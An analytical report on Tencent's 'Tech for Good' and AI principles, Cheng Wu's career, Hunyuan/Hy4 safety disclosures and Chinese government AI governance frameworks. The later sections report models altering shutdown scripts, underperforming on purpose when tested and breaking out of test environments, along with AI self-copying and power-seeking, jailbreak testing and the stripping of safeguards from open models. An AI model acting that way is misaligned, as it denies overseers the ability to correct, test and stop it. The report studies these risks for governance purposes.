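# Cheng Wu, Tencent's "Tech for Good" and the Company's Position on AI Risk

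## Who is Cheng Wu, and whose idea is "Tech for Good"?

Tencent is a Chinese internet company that began in 1998 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2004. It runs the messaging services WeChat and QQ, which reach more than a billion people. It also produces video games, films and online novels, and sells advertising, cloud computing and payment services. Since 2019 its mission has been "Tech for Good" (科技向善), which means using technology for good purposes and taking responsibility for its misuse. In recent years the company has extended the phrase to artificial intelligence as "AI for Good" (AI向善).

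Cheng Wu (程武) was a Tencent vice president who ran its film and online literature businesses and argued publicly that technology and culture should serve each other. Other people at Tencent came up with the slogan "Tech for Good" and made the company's best-known statements on AI.

Cheng Wu's family name is Cheng, but English-language sources also call him Wu Cheng or Edward Cheng. Tencent's English account of its 2018 entertainment conference calls him "Wu" in one passage and later uses "Wu" for Wu Wenhui, who ran Tencent's literature business at the time.

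### Cheng's career

Cheng earned a physics degree at Tsinghua University and later an executive MBA at Washington University's Olin school. He joined Tencent in 2009, according to *Two Tencent VPs Are Demoted as Chinese Internet Giant Streamlines Core Management* (Lv, 2022), and became a vice president, chief executive of the production house Tencent Pictures and head of public relations. *Two Tencent Vice Presidents Step Down* (Ding, 2022) also lists him as chairman of Tencent's comics business and a director of Maoyan Entertainment, China's top film-ticketing platform.

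In April 2020 Cheng became chief executive of China Literature, an online publisher. The company was replacing its founders with Tencent executives, and Caixin's *China Literature Replaces Founding Managers With Team of Tencent Executives* (2020) put Tencent's stake at 57%. Cheng already knew the business from 2018, when he took charge of China Literature's purchase of New Classics Media, a studio that could turn the publisher's novels into films and series.

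He left these posts in two steps. On 30 June 2022 Tencent told its staff in an internal circular that Cheng would give up the vice-presidency and keep China Literature. Lv reports that he also gave up his other Tencent posts, which a source close to the company described as nominal, but Ding, writing on the same day, describes him as still running Tencent Pictures. On 10 May 2023 he resigned as chief executive and director of China Literature and stayed on as a consultant. The company's *Resignation of Executive Director and Change of Chief Executive Officer* (2023) gives the reason as a "change of his personal life plan". *Tencent’s China Literature Falls After Naming Second CEO in Three Years* (Dou, 2023) gives his age as 49 and describes a letter to staff in which his successor, Hou Xiaonan, named AI-generated content as a future focus for the publisher.

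It is unclear whether or when Cheng formally left Tencent; neither the company nor the business press seems to have announced it. The safest description is that he was a Tencent vice president until mid-2022 and the head of a Tencent subsidiary until May 2023. By April 2024 he was chief executive of a separate listed company, Huayi Tencent Entertainment (2024). Despite its name, its chairman came from the Chinese investment firm Hony Capital, and it later became Hony Media Group. Hony Media Group's *Annual Report 2025* still lists Cheng as chief executive and opens with an enthusiastic statement on "AI + content" signed by the chairman, John Zhao. By June 2026 the chief executive was Yuen Hoi Po and Cheng sat on the executive committee, according to Public Technologies' *Hony Media Group files list of directors with Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026).

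### Neo-Culture Creativity

Cheng's own idea is Neo-Culture Creativity (新文创), which he presented on 23 April 2018. For six years Tencent had run its games, comics, novels and films under a strategy it called "pan-entertainment", adapting one story or set of characters across several media. Cheng kept this approach and gave it a cultural purpose. Tencent (2018) describes the aim as "mutualism between cultural and industrial values", meaning that a commercially successful work should also add to the culture, and cultural depth should make it sell for longer.

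Cheng said the upgrade meant that Tencent would think more systematically about the value a piece of intellectual property carries, and would create such property differently, by drawing on more partners and cultural resources. His programme had five points: standards that weigh culture alongside industry, wider communities, richer digital experiences, attention to cutting-edge technology, and patience. He emphasized patience because "culture is a product of time" and even one good work takes years. Only one of the five points was about technology, which he treated as something to watch and prepare for. The closest the event came to the dangers of AI was probably a remake of the first *Terminator*, with James Cameron among the producers, which was one of the films Tencent Pictures announced that day.

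Three years later, Cheng restated the strategy at a Tencent culture conference in Shanghai. *Tencent seeks to tell better stories about China* (He, 2021) reports three proposals he made there. Content should "take root in traditional culture" and "tell China stories well", the latter a stock phrase of official cultural policy. Tencent should build an ecosystem in which people incubate ideas and create content together, and it should use technology to empower and educate readers. These proposals concern what Tencent makes and who makes it, not what technology might do to people.

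His January 2021 essay for HAS Magazine, a humanities and arts publication, comes closer to one. *Using Technology and Culture to Create New Hope* starts from the pandemic, which had cut people off from one another and at its peak kept 1.5 billion children out of school. Online connections were multiplying at the same time, so Cheng argues that culture supported by technology "may be the best antidote" to anxiety. His main evidence is three Tencent products.

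The Mogao Caves Cloud Museum is a small program inside WeChat and QQ that Tencent built with the Dunhuang Academy. The caves and their Buddhist murals are at Dunhuang, in north-west China. Each day the program sends users a digitised mural and the fable that goes with it. Users can also record voices for animated versions of the stories and share them, and Cheng narrated one about good and evil. He reports 21 million visits and attributes the reach to social media being both a private channel between friends and a mass medium, which lets an old story pass from person to person and still find an enormous audience.

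The television drama *Joy of Life*, adapted from an internet novel, had more than 16 billion views by Cheng's figures. Its hero suffers a good deal but keeps his sense of justice. Cheng presents this as an ideal that Chinese intellectuals have admired for centuries, and says the adaptation brought it to people who would never have read the book. The last example is the game *Honor of Kings*, whose July 2020 version drew on the Three Kingdoms period (220 to 280 AD). The developers invited experts to advise on the period's politics, geography and daily life. One of them, the historian Ge Jianxiong, said a game should respect historical values without being bound by historical fact.

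Cheng's examples reflect a worry about the gap between generations. Chinese parents who grew up with little television now have children who have never known life without the internet, and Cheng thinks the old must learn from the young if traditional culture is to survive. (He calls this "post-figurative", a term from the anthropologist Margaret Mead, but Mead called it "prefigurative" and used "postfigurative" for children learning from their elders.) He ends by arguing that technology and culture "have never been on opposing sides" and that each depends on the other, because technology helps culture reach people and "only culture can give new meaning to science and technology".

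The evidence is weak for such a broad claim. Visits and views show that people used Tencent's products during lockdown, but not that the products relieved anyone's anxiety, let alone that technology and culture never conflict. Cheng gives no example of a technology damaging a culture, or of Tencent holding back a product because it might. He writes that Tencent wants games to be a positive influence, but does not mention compulsive play by children, a problem the company was by then treating as its responsibility.

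The essay mentions neither AI nor Tech for Good. Web searches under 程武 and Cheng Wu found no other speech or article in which he uses the phrase 科技向善 or discusses AI, though he may have done so at an event with no online record.

### Where the slogan came from

Cheng's theme and the slogan appeared together in Tencent's corporate language. *腾讯二十 向善而行* ("Tencent at Twenty, Moving Toward Good"), the company's social responsibility report for 2018, names technology and culture as the two drivers of its social responsibility and Tech for Good as the vision they should serve. Since Cheng ran public relations for a time, he may well have helped publicise the slogan, but the accounts of its origin credit other people.

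Tech for Good began in the Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy and social research body. The institute's *Tech for Good* dates the project from 2017 and defines it as developing and using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose". Under this definition, Tencent should release the potential of new technology so that it benefits most people, and meet its social responsibility through its products and services, so that people use technology well and do not misuse it. The institute planned to pursue this through an annual forum, surveys, studies of user behaviour and social impact, and an award.

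CUHK Law's *Jason Si*, a biography from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, names the institute's head, the legal scholar Jason Si (司晓), as the project's initiator. (It translates the name as "Tech for Social Good"; the Chinese is the same.) Such biographies usually rely on what their subjects supply, but nobody seems to dispute the credit. Tony Zhang, a co-founder of Tencent, described Tech for Good most practically, as a "product ability". The institute's page does not explain the phrase, but it most naturally means that doing good should be a skill that product designers can improve, rather than charity that the company adds afterwards.

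Pony Ma (马化腾), co-founder and chief executive, turned the project into company policy. In his letter for the 2018 social responsibility report, he wrote that Tencent had spent the past year promoting Tech for Good and that he hoped it would become part of the company's vision and mission. He described the principle as using technology well, avoiding its abuse, and stamping out its malicious use. His examples were a facial recognition system that, with the police, had helped more than 1,000 families find missing relatives in two years; a parental control platform against game addiction; and accessible design in WeChat and QQ. In the same report, another co-founder, Charles Chen (陈一丹), called technology a double-edged sword.

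Ma took the idea to China's annual political meetings in March 2019, where the most important of his seven proposals called for technology ethics and Tech for Good. By November, Tencent (2019) had announced "Technology for Good" as its "new mission and vision". The full Chinese wording is 用户为本，科技向善, roughly "users first, technology for good".

In his essay, Cheng writes only about spreading benefits, whereas the institute's definition also makes Tencent answerable for misuse. But the definition includes no test for distinguishing beneficial uses from misuse. Such a test matters because the same facial recognition system can find a lost child or follow a dissident, and Ma mentions only the first use in his letter.

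### From Tech for Good to AI for Good

Seng Yee Lau, a senior executive vice president in charge of marketing and global brands, applied the slogan to AI at the AI Everything Summit in Dubai (30 April to 1 May 2019). In *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*, Lau (2019) proposed "AI for Good" as Tencent's mission in AI and "Responsible AI" as the way to pursue it. He quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and called AI so dynamic and unpredictable that "unintended consequences may follow". He therefore rejected the idea that technology is neutral. He said the pivotal word in "artificial intelligence" is "artificial", by which he meant that people must reflect on the technology and intervene in it.

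Lau then turned to what Tencent was doing, on three scales:

- **Products.** Tencent should make information accessible to everyone, ensure "algorithmic equality", and use AI to restore damaged art. His example of restoration was the Mogao Caves, the same site Cheng would write about two years later.
- **The country.** More than 360 Chinese cities had connected public services to WeChat. Some 40% of the users of Tencent's tutoring service were students in smaller cities, and AI could bring the knowledge of senior doctors to rural ones. He gave an accuracy of 96.93% for a system that locates colorectal polyps in real time.
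- **The planet.** Tencent wanted to work on food, energy and water. A team from its AI lab and agricultural experts had come second in a greenhouse contest at Wageningen University by growing cucumbers with AI.

After quoting Hawking on the possibility that AI could be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, Lau changes the subject. The one concrete danger he discusses at length is a widening gap between people who have access to digital technology and people who do not, which Tencent's products could plausibly help narrow. For unpredictable AI, he proposes human intervention but does not say who would intervene, when, or with what power to stop a system. He says that no company or country can manage alone, and he calls for governance by many parties, including governments, companies, universities and users.

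"AI for Good" later became central to Tencent's reporting. The phrase is in the title of Tencent's social value report for 2024, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024*, and a chapter of the next year's report, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, presents AI for Good as the necessary extension of Tech for Good. The chapter divides the idea into three layers. Development should start from human needs (目中有人, "having people in view"). The limits of what AI can do, and the values it follows, should be consistent with human welfare (与人对齐, "aligned with people"). Its applications should actually help society (与人为善, "doing good to people").

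The middle layer uses the term "alignment" from AI safety research, where it means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Tencent acknowledges that AI is not good by nature. It assigns the first responsibility to developers, but also gives a role to regulation, public scrutiny and users. Tencent says its method is to build its five Responsible AI Principles, which succeeded a 2018 framework called ARCC, into the design of its technology. The chapter contains far more about applications, which Tencent sorts into two groups. "+AI" means adding AI to existing products, such as tools that help deaf users of QQ follow a conversation. "AI+" means building something new, such as a model that helps doctors analyse pathology slides or an agent for research on ancient oracle-bone script.

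The S Summits, the conferences on "sustainable social value" that Tencent co-hosts, have the same emphasis. The core theme of the summit in Beijing on 3 December 2025 was AI for Good. Tencent's *S Summit 2025* (2025) puts attendance in the hall at 1,400, while Tencent's report for that year puts it at 1,600 and adds 19.6 million online views. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, spoke at the summit about frameworks for keeping intelligent systems trustworthy and fair. Tencent warned that AI, "used poorly", could widen the gaps it was meant to close, a danger Lau had also emphasized in Dubai.

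At the third summit, in December 2026, the theme shifted from AI for Good to making the age of AI an age of people. 财经网's *腾讯S大会* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news site, describes charity workers who used AI to cut the time needed to plan visits to 500 households from a day to an hour. It also describes a village teacher in Guizhou with no technical training who built a three-dimensional geography lesson, and museum staff in Hebei who created a data platform for 10,000 yuan by typing out what they needed. Chen Juhong, the Tencent vice president in charge of social value, concluded that when less technical skill is needed, the people who know a problem best can solve it themselves. This is a real benefit and closely fits the first part of the institute's 2017 definition. 财经网 lists forum topics including work, education, cultural heritage, climate and the protection of minors, of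 which only the last directly concerns preventing misuse.

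## What do Tencent's AI principles require, and can anyone check them?

Tencent has published two sets of AI principles. Under the first, ARCC, from 2018, AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Tencent added the five Responsible AI Principles in 2026 and describes Tech for Good as their foundation. Outsiders can check some of what Tencent does under these principles, such as the certificates it holds and how its released models behave. But Tencent has not published where its "safety red lines" are, so outsiders cannot check its promise to set them, which is the commitment that matters most for dangerous AI.

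### ARCC

Pony Ma named the four properties in late 2018, and Jason Si put them into English as ARCC, pronounced "ark". The Tencent Research Institute's page about the framework gives the reason for the pun, which is that Noah's Ark preserved the fire of human civilisation and AI needs an "ethical ark" to develop healthily. Si presented ARCC to foreign readers in May 2019 in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*. An editor's note to the version on the news site TechNode, Si (2019), identifies him as the author. The institute later revised the wording slightly in a slide deck, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020).

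Under "available", the institute wants AI to reach as many people as possible, but it also asks for respect for rights and cultural diversity, and it goes into most detail on fairness. Data should be accurate, current, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative, and developers should find and remove bias while they build a system, which the institute calls "ethics by design". It lists audits, impact assessments and ethics boards only as "potential" mechanisms. Si's example is Miying, Tencent's cancer screening system, which in 2019 was working with radiologists in hundreds of local hospitals. He says it had analyzed billions of medical images and picked out hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases for experts to examine. These figures show impressive reach, but Si does not give the share of flagged patients who had cancer, the number of cancers the system missed, or the comparison between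 groups of patients that the fairness clause would call for.

A "reliable" system should withstand cyberattacks and accidents, pass rigorous tests before use, and protect privacy by design. Si's example is Tencent's self-driving cars, which were at Level 3, meaning that the car drives itself under some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Tencent drove them for more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before it obtained a licence to test on public roads in Shenzhen. That test is at least measurable, but many motorists drive a thousand kilometres in a month, so it would catch common faults and miss most rare ones. ARCC doesn't specify what distance or failure rate would be enough.

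On paper, "comprehensible" is probably the most demanding of the four principles. Si concedes that even developers cannot see what happens inside a deep neural network, and that after a car crash it might take years to find the fault. ARCC therefore calls for explanations rather than full technical disclosure, with more detail for regulators than for users. People should be able to challenge decisions that AI systems make, and anyone harmed should get relief. Si adds that AI development "should not be a secret undertaking by commercial companies" and that companies should have to tell customers what a system is for, how it works, what its limits are and what effects it has. The 2020 slides are more cautious about disclosure, adding privacy and safety to intellectual property as grounds for disclosing less. Si cites no Tencent product that meets this principle.

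"Controllable" means that people stay in charge, "always", as Si puts it. The institute says that AI should not endanger individuals or the human species, that someone should "define the boundary of AI application", and that any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence should serve humanity. In the 2020 slides, humans also take responsibility for AI. Si again gives no product example, but he does offer a rule that the benefits of AI should substantially outweigh its potential risks, though fear of human extinction should not stop people from pursuing the technology. The institute's version of the rule weighs benefits against "controllable risks", which leaves out the risks that nobody can control, though this may just be loose drafting. Neither version specifies who weighs the benefits and risks, or what happens if the benefits are too small.

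### The five principles of 2026

Tencent formally published ARCC's successor in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), its annual account of non-financial performance. On its website, Tencent makes these commitments, in shortened form:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good.
2. Tencent keeps refining its management of AI risks, including privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and misuse.
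3. It has a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks during research, deployment and operation. This includes setting safety red lines and improving its protective measures.
4. It tells users what its AI can and cannot do.
5. It contributes to technical standards and works with others on responsible development.

Tencent's principles keep ARCC's concern for human welfare, privacy and fairness but drop several of its stronger demands. They no longer include a user's right to challenge a decision or a victim's claim to relief, and they omit algorithmic audits, human control and artificial general intelligence. ARCC called for companies to explain particular decisions where appropriate, but Tencent now promises to explain only a system's general abilities and limits.

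The new text improves on ARCC mainly by describing what Tencent does. ARCC listed qualities that good AI should have, whereas the new text's statement that "we have established" a response mechanism is a factual claim that could be false. The mechanism also continues after launch, while ARCC's section on reliability dealt mostly with testing before launch. The red lines are also new. In his foreword to Tencent's social value report for 2025, Ma compares them to the guardrails and signs that a road needs as well as a firm surface. Tencent calls AI safety an "invisible infrastructure" in the same passage.

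A red line is useful to an outsider only if it names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. It must also specify a test for that ability, the score at which Tencent must act, and the action Tencent would then take, such as withholding the model. Tencent gives none of these in the principles or in the report that introduced them.

### What an outsider could check

None of the five principles includes a threshold, a test, a responsible body, a deadline or a published result. The surrounding chapter of the 2025 report provides some of these details.

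| Commitment | What Tencent discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Serve humanity | Examples of useful products | Any use of AI that would count as a breach |
| Manage privacy, security, fairness and misuse | Reviews before launch, simulated attacks, a certificate for Tencent Cloud | Results of the reviews and attacks |
| Set red lines and respond to risks | A technical committee, monitoring after launch | The red lines, response times, a record of AI incidents |
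| Tell users about limits | Labels on AI-generated content | Error rates for its AI products |
| Work with the industry | Two named testing standards, a signed industry pledge | A measure of what Tencent's contribution changed |

The responsible body is the AI Technical Committee, which coordinates technical work across departments and assesses the security of AI projects. It oversees working groups on evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. Its members are the AI technical leads of Tencent's business groups, so they know the systems well but are assessing their own groups' products. Tencent does not say whether the committee can stop a release.

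Before launch, technical, security, operational and legal staff review a product together. After launch, Tencent uses automated monitoring and manual sampling to track accuracy, stability and fairness. It also runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and has built a platform that scans models for vulnerabilities. These measures are sensible, and they must take real work at a company with more than 700 AI use cases across its products. But Tencent publishes no count of successful attacks, failed reviews or delayed launches.

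Tencent Cloud's certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the company. An auditor can use the standard to check whether an organisation has the required processes and follows them. The certificate doesn't show whether a particular model will help someone build a weapon.

Tencent sets much more precise rules elsewhere in the same report. Its security teams must contain a network intrusion within 30 minutes and begin restoring service within three minutes of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic. They must deal with critical vulnerabilities within two hours and standard ones within three days. In mainland China, minors may log in to Tencent's games only between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which any parent can check.

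Tencent would presumably explain its vagueness on AI by saying that the field is young. It writes that there is "no universal blueprint" for governing AI's risks, and a dangerous ability is harder to measure than the time it takes to restore a server. That is a fair reason for setting provisional thresholds, but not for leaving out who makes the final decision or the results of tests that Tencent already runs.

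### Evidence from the Hunyuan models

The best place to look for the principles in practice is Hunyuan, Tencent's family of large AI models, which it now brands as Hy. Tencent publishes the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of many of these models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Outsiders can test these models themselves, but Tencent cannot recall them if someone finds something dangerous. Testing before release therefore matters more than it would for a model that stays on the company's servers.

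Tencent released an early version of its newest flagship model, Hy4. The model card, Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, covers architecture and usefulness in detail but includes no safety evaluation. It reports a blind comparison in which 163 of Tencent's own experts rated the output of different models on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview scored an average of 2.99, against 2.92 for GLM 5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3, two rival Chinese models. The card lists as known limitations that the model reasons too long about complex tasks and tends to over-check its own work. The developers add that they "would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

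This is a reasonable way to develop ordinary software, and Tencent credits it with making the previous model substantially better. But it is poorly suited to enforcing red lines, because if a safeguard against biological misuse fails, finding out after the weights are public is too late. Tencent may have run safety tests without publishing the results, but a reader of the card can't tell.

Tencent's tone changed when it launched the finished model, Hy4, on 4 November. Tencent (2026) named cybersecurity and biological safety as the focus of its approach to responsible open-source development. It also promised to release the weights and system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, "in the coming days". Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company had limited the cybersecurity data in the model's training to reduce the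 risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

The most concrete restraint Tencent has announced for Hunyuan is limiting what a model learns. This restraint may be recent, since Tencent's own security experts helped build some of the preview's training data, though that data could have been purely defensive. Outsiders can partly check Tencent's claim by testing how well Hy4 attacks software. They can also undo some of the restraint by training the model further on the missing material.

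TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 20 November. It is unclear whether the system cards came out with them. If the cards contain test designs, scores and a reason for judging the model safe to release, they would be a large improvement on anything in the principles.

### Outside assessments

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, has tested models from 15 leading developers, including Tencent's Hunyuan. Its monitoring platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It uses existing benchmarks to measure models' dangerous abilities and safeguards, and derives a risk index for each area. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, singles out Hunyuan as a family whose index "rises steeply in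 biological risks".

The summary has no separate figure for Hunyuan, so the rise could come from greater knowledge of biology, weaker refusals, or both. Results across the field suggest that weak refusals were widespread. On one benchmark of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Concordia also tried 31 jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Hunyuan did not consistently score above 80, as only the Claude and GPT families did.

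These tests predate Hy4, and such models change a lot in a year. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, and its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Comparing Hunyuan's current score on those indices with Tencent's own system card would be the most useful check now available on the company's claims about misuse.

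The best-known comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), leaves Tencent out. The institute is an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and for the index, published in July, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- and DeepSeek an F. The best grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute judged that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership of their own. It also criticised all three for not publishing a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The grades are not evidence about Tencent's models, but Tencent would probably face the same criticism, since it does not appear to have published a framework either. *Common Elements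 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that studies these frameworks, listed twelve developers that had one in 2025, and Tencent was not among them.

Publishing a safety framework would not guarantee that outsiders could check Tencent's commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median score of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would still have scored only 54%. The paper criticizes commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. Tencent's principles are vaguer still, because they lack even imperfect thresholds that an outsider could argue about.

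### Reputation or restraint?

Critics of corporate AI ethics call this "ethics washing", where a company publishes agreeable principles to look responsible and head off stricter rules, but doesn't change its products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI needs a ten commandments* argues that when companies' rules are unclear, they risk becoming negotiable and violations become hard to spot. It is about American companies, but the argument also fits Tencent's red lines well. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' behavior, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

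Tencent published its principles in a report on environmental, social and governance matters, which gives the suspicion some support. Investors and rating agencies are an important audience for such reports, and Tencent notes in this one that the rating firm MSCI had raised its grade from BBB to A. The upgrade came in October 2025, months before the principles appeared, so they cannot have caused it. Still, a company has an obvious reason to want a page on responsible AI in such a report, even if the page doesn't change any of its products.

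Si offered a reply to this objection in 2019, before anyone raised it against the current principles. He placed ethical frameworks at the light end of a range of rules that runs from social conventions and self-regulation, through binding standards and regulations, to criminal law for malicious use and then international law, such as a possible convention on autonomous weapons. The institute likewise says that "ethics is just the beginning". On this view, principles are meant to give teams working on products as different as medical scans and chatbots a common list of concerns, and numerical thresholds belong in the more precise standards that the principles prepare for.

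Tencent helped draft two standards for the World Digital Technology Academy, one on testing the security of generative AI applications and one on testing large language models. Testing standards are a real step from general values towards something a third party can apply. Tencent was also among the first signatories of a pledge on AI security from China's AI industry alliance, which commits Tencent to work on evaluation benchmarks and supply-chain security.

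But the reply also creates an expectation that the principles will lead to something firmer, and the 2026 text came more than seven years after ARCC. In that time Tencent added internal procedures and helped write standards, but its public commitments to users weakened. Helping to write a standard also does not show that Hunyuan met it.

Tencent could best answer the charge of ethics washing by pointing to a case where it gave something up to follow its principles, such as a model it held back or a feature it removed after a failed review. No such case seems to be public. The limit on Hy4's cybersecurity data comes closest, because the same knowledge helps people defend computer systems, so a model without it may be less useful to paying customers.

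## How do Tencent's principles compare with the Chinese government's AI documents?

Most of what Tencent asks of AI also appears in the Chinese government's documents, often in the same words, but those documents go into much more detail about dangerous AI. Since 2024 the standards committee TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. It covers weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The framework is voluntary. The rules Tencent must obey deal mainly with the content its AI produces, which Tencent's ARCC principles don't mention.

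### The 2019 Governance Principles

On 17 June 2019, some months after Pony Ma named ARCC's four properties, a government expert committee issued eight principles for responsible AI. The table lists each principle, as translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), beside its nearest equivalent in ARCC.

| 2019 principle | What it asks for | Counterpart in ARCC |
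|---|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves human well-being, with no malicious use | Mostly: AI should serve humanity and respect rights |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity, no bias in data or algorithms | Yes, under "available" |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Wide access, green development, no data or platform monopolies | Access only |
| Respect for privacy | Limits on data collection, a right to know and choose | Partly: privacy by design, under "reliable" |
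| Security and controllability | Explainable, reliable, controllable and auditable systems | Yes, under three of the four properties |
| Shared responsibility | Clear duties for developers, users and beneficiaries | Partly: relief for people whom AI harms |
| Open collaboration | Cooperation across disciplines, sectors and borders | None |
| Agile governance | Rules that keep up with the technology, research on future risks | Partly: ARCC mentions superintelligence but not how rules should change |

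The clause on monopolies would probably restrict Tencent the most, since the company holds a great deal of data and runs some of China's largest platforms. ARCC includes a promise of relief for people harmed by AI but doesn't divide responsibility among the developer, the operator and the user, so a victim would not know whom to ask for it.

Tencent's Responsible AI Principles of 2026 are closer to the government's list on two points. They include commitments to cooperate with others and to keep refining risk management, which roughly match the government's principles of open collaboration and agile governance.

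Both texts use the word "controllable", but with different meanings. The committee treats controllability as one of several technical qualities that developers should "continuously improve", and says systems should "gradually" become auditable and traceable. In ARCC, it means that people should always be in charge. The committee's version is easier to turn into engineering work, though ARCC states the goal more clearly. Neither text rules out releasing a system that people cannot control.

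The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI more than a year before ARCC, and Xi Jinping repeated the phrase at a Politburo study session in October 2018. "Reliable" and "controllable" were already official vocabulary when Tencent adopted them, so the dates don't show that the government copied Tencent. "Available" and "comprehensible" look more like the company's own additions. ARCC might have influenced the committee's mention of explainability, but researchers and governments elsewhere were also asking for it.

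### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology (such as unexplainable models, poisoned training data and insecure computing facilities), and application risks, which come from its use and range from cyberattacks and crime to propaganda and discrimination. It matches these risks with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures, and adds guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

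For example, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. To address this risk, it says developers should keep sensitive data on these subjects out of the training material and be able to trace the final use of their systems.

The same version also describes AI copying itself, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". But it lists this under ethical risks, where the countermeasures are mostly about discrimination. The only countermeasure relevant to a takeover calls for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

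The second version, from September 2025, did more about this. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and "circuit breakers" or "one-click control" should be available for extreme situations. TC260 now acknowledged that extremists might get dangerous knowledge about weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents. It also warned that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, though Sheehan and Singer find its proposed remedy, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.

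Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily. He wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability.

The current version appeared on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped TC260 draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats misbehavior by models as something that has already happened, citing reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. In the preface, TC260 says AI is beginning to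 improve itself and asks whether its speed and direction will escape human control. TC260 also wants research on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

This is much more specific than Tencent's promise to set "safety red lines". A developer can learn from TC260's text which abilities to worry about and, at least roughly, what to do about them. Under the 2024 guidelines, service providers should also report safety incidents to the authorities, and developers should make sure that commercial products can be returned to an earlier version. Tencent promises in its principles to respond to risks but does not say whom it would tell.

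Framework 3.0 also lists as a weakness of open models such as Hy4 that users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Tencent's limit on Hy4's cybersecurity data is the same kind of measure TC260 proposed in 2024 for data on weapons.

The framework still lacks the numerical thresholds needed to test whether a system has crossed a red line. The first version proposed registering systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but didn't specify the threshold. The second version graded risk by a system's intelligence, use and scale, a scheme Sheehan and Singer call "a bit bureaucratic". TC260's catalogue could help an outsider ask Tencent better questions, but not decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

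### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The eight principles and the framework are voluntary guidance, not law. AGORA, a database of AI policy, describes the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "aspirational". But such guidance carries more weight in China than that word suggests. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told China's state television in September 2026 that regulators can measure companies against Framework 3.0.

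In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, a deputy director at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described how the measuring might work. A company would assess itself, a third party would verify the result, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Tencent's principles cover research, deployment and operation but leave out withdrawal, which is difficult for a company that gives its models away.

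The binding rules are narrower. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require Tencent to:

- uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that the law forbids, such as calls to subvert state power or split the country
- use lawful training data, guard against discrimination and protect personal information
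- stop and remove illegal content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter to regulators
- undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator, if a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require Tencent to put visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Since Tencent also runs platforms where people share such content, it must check uploads for these labels and warn users. The labels Tencent describes in its account of responsible AI are therefore largely a legal duty and weak evidence that its principles changed anything.

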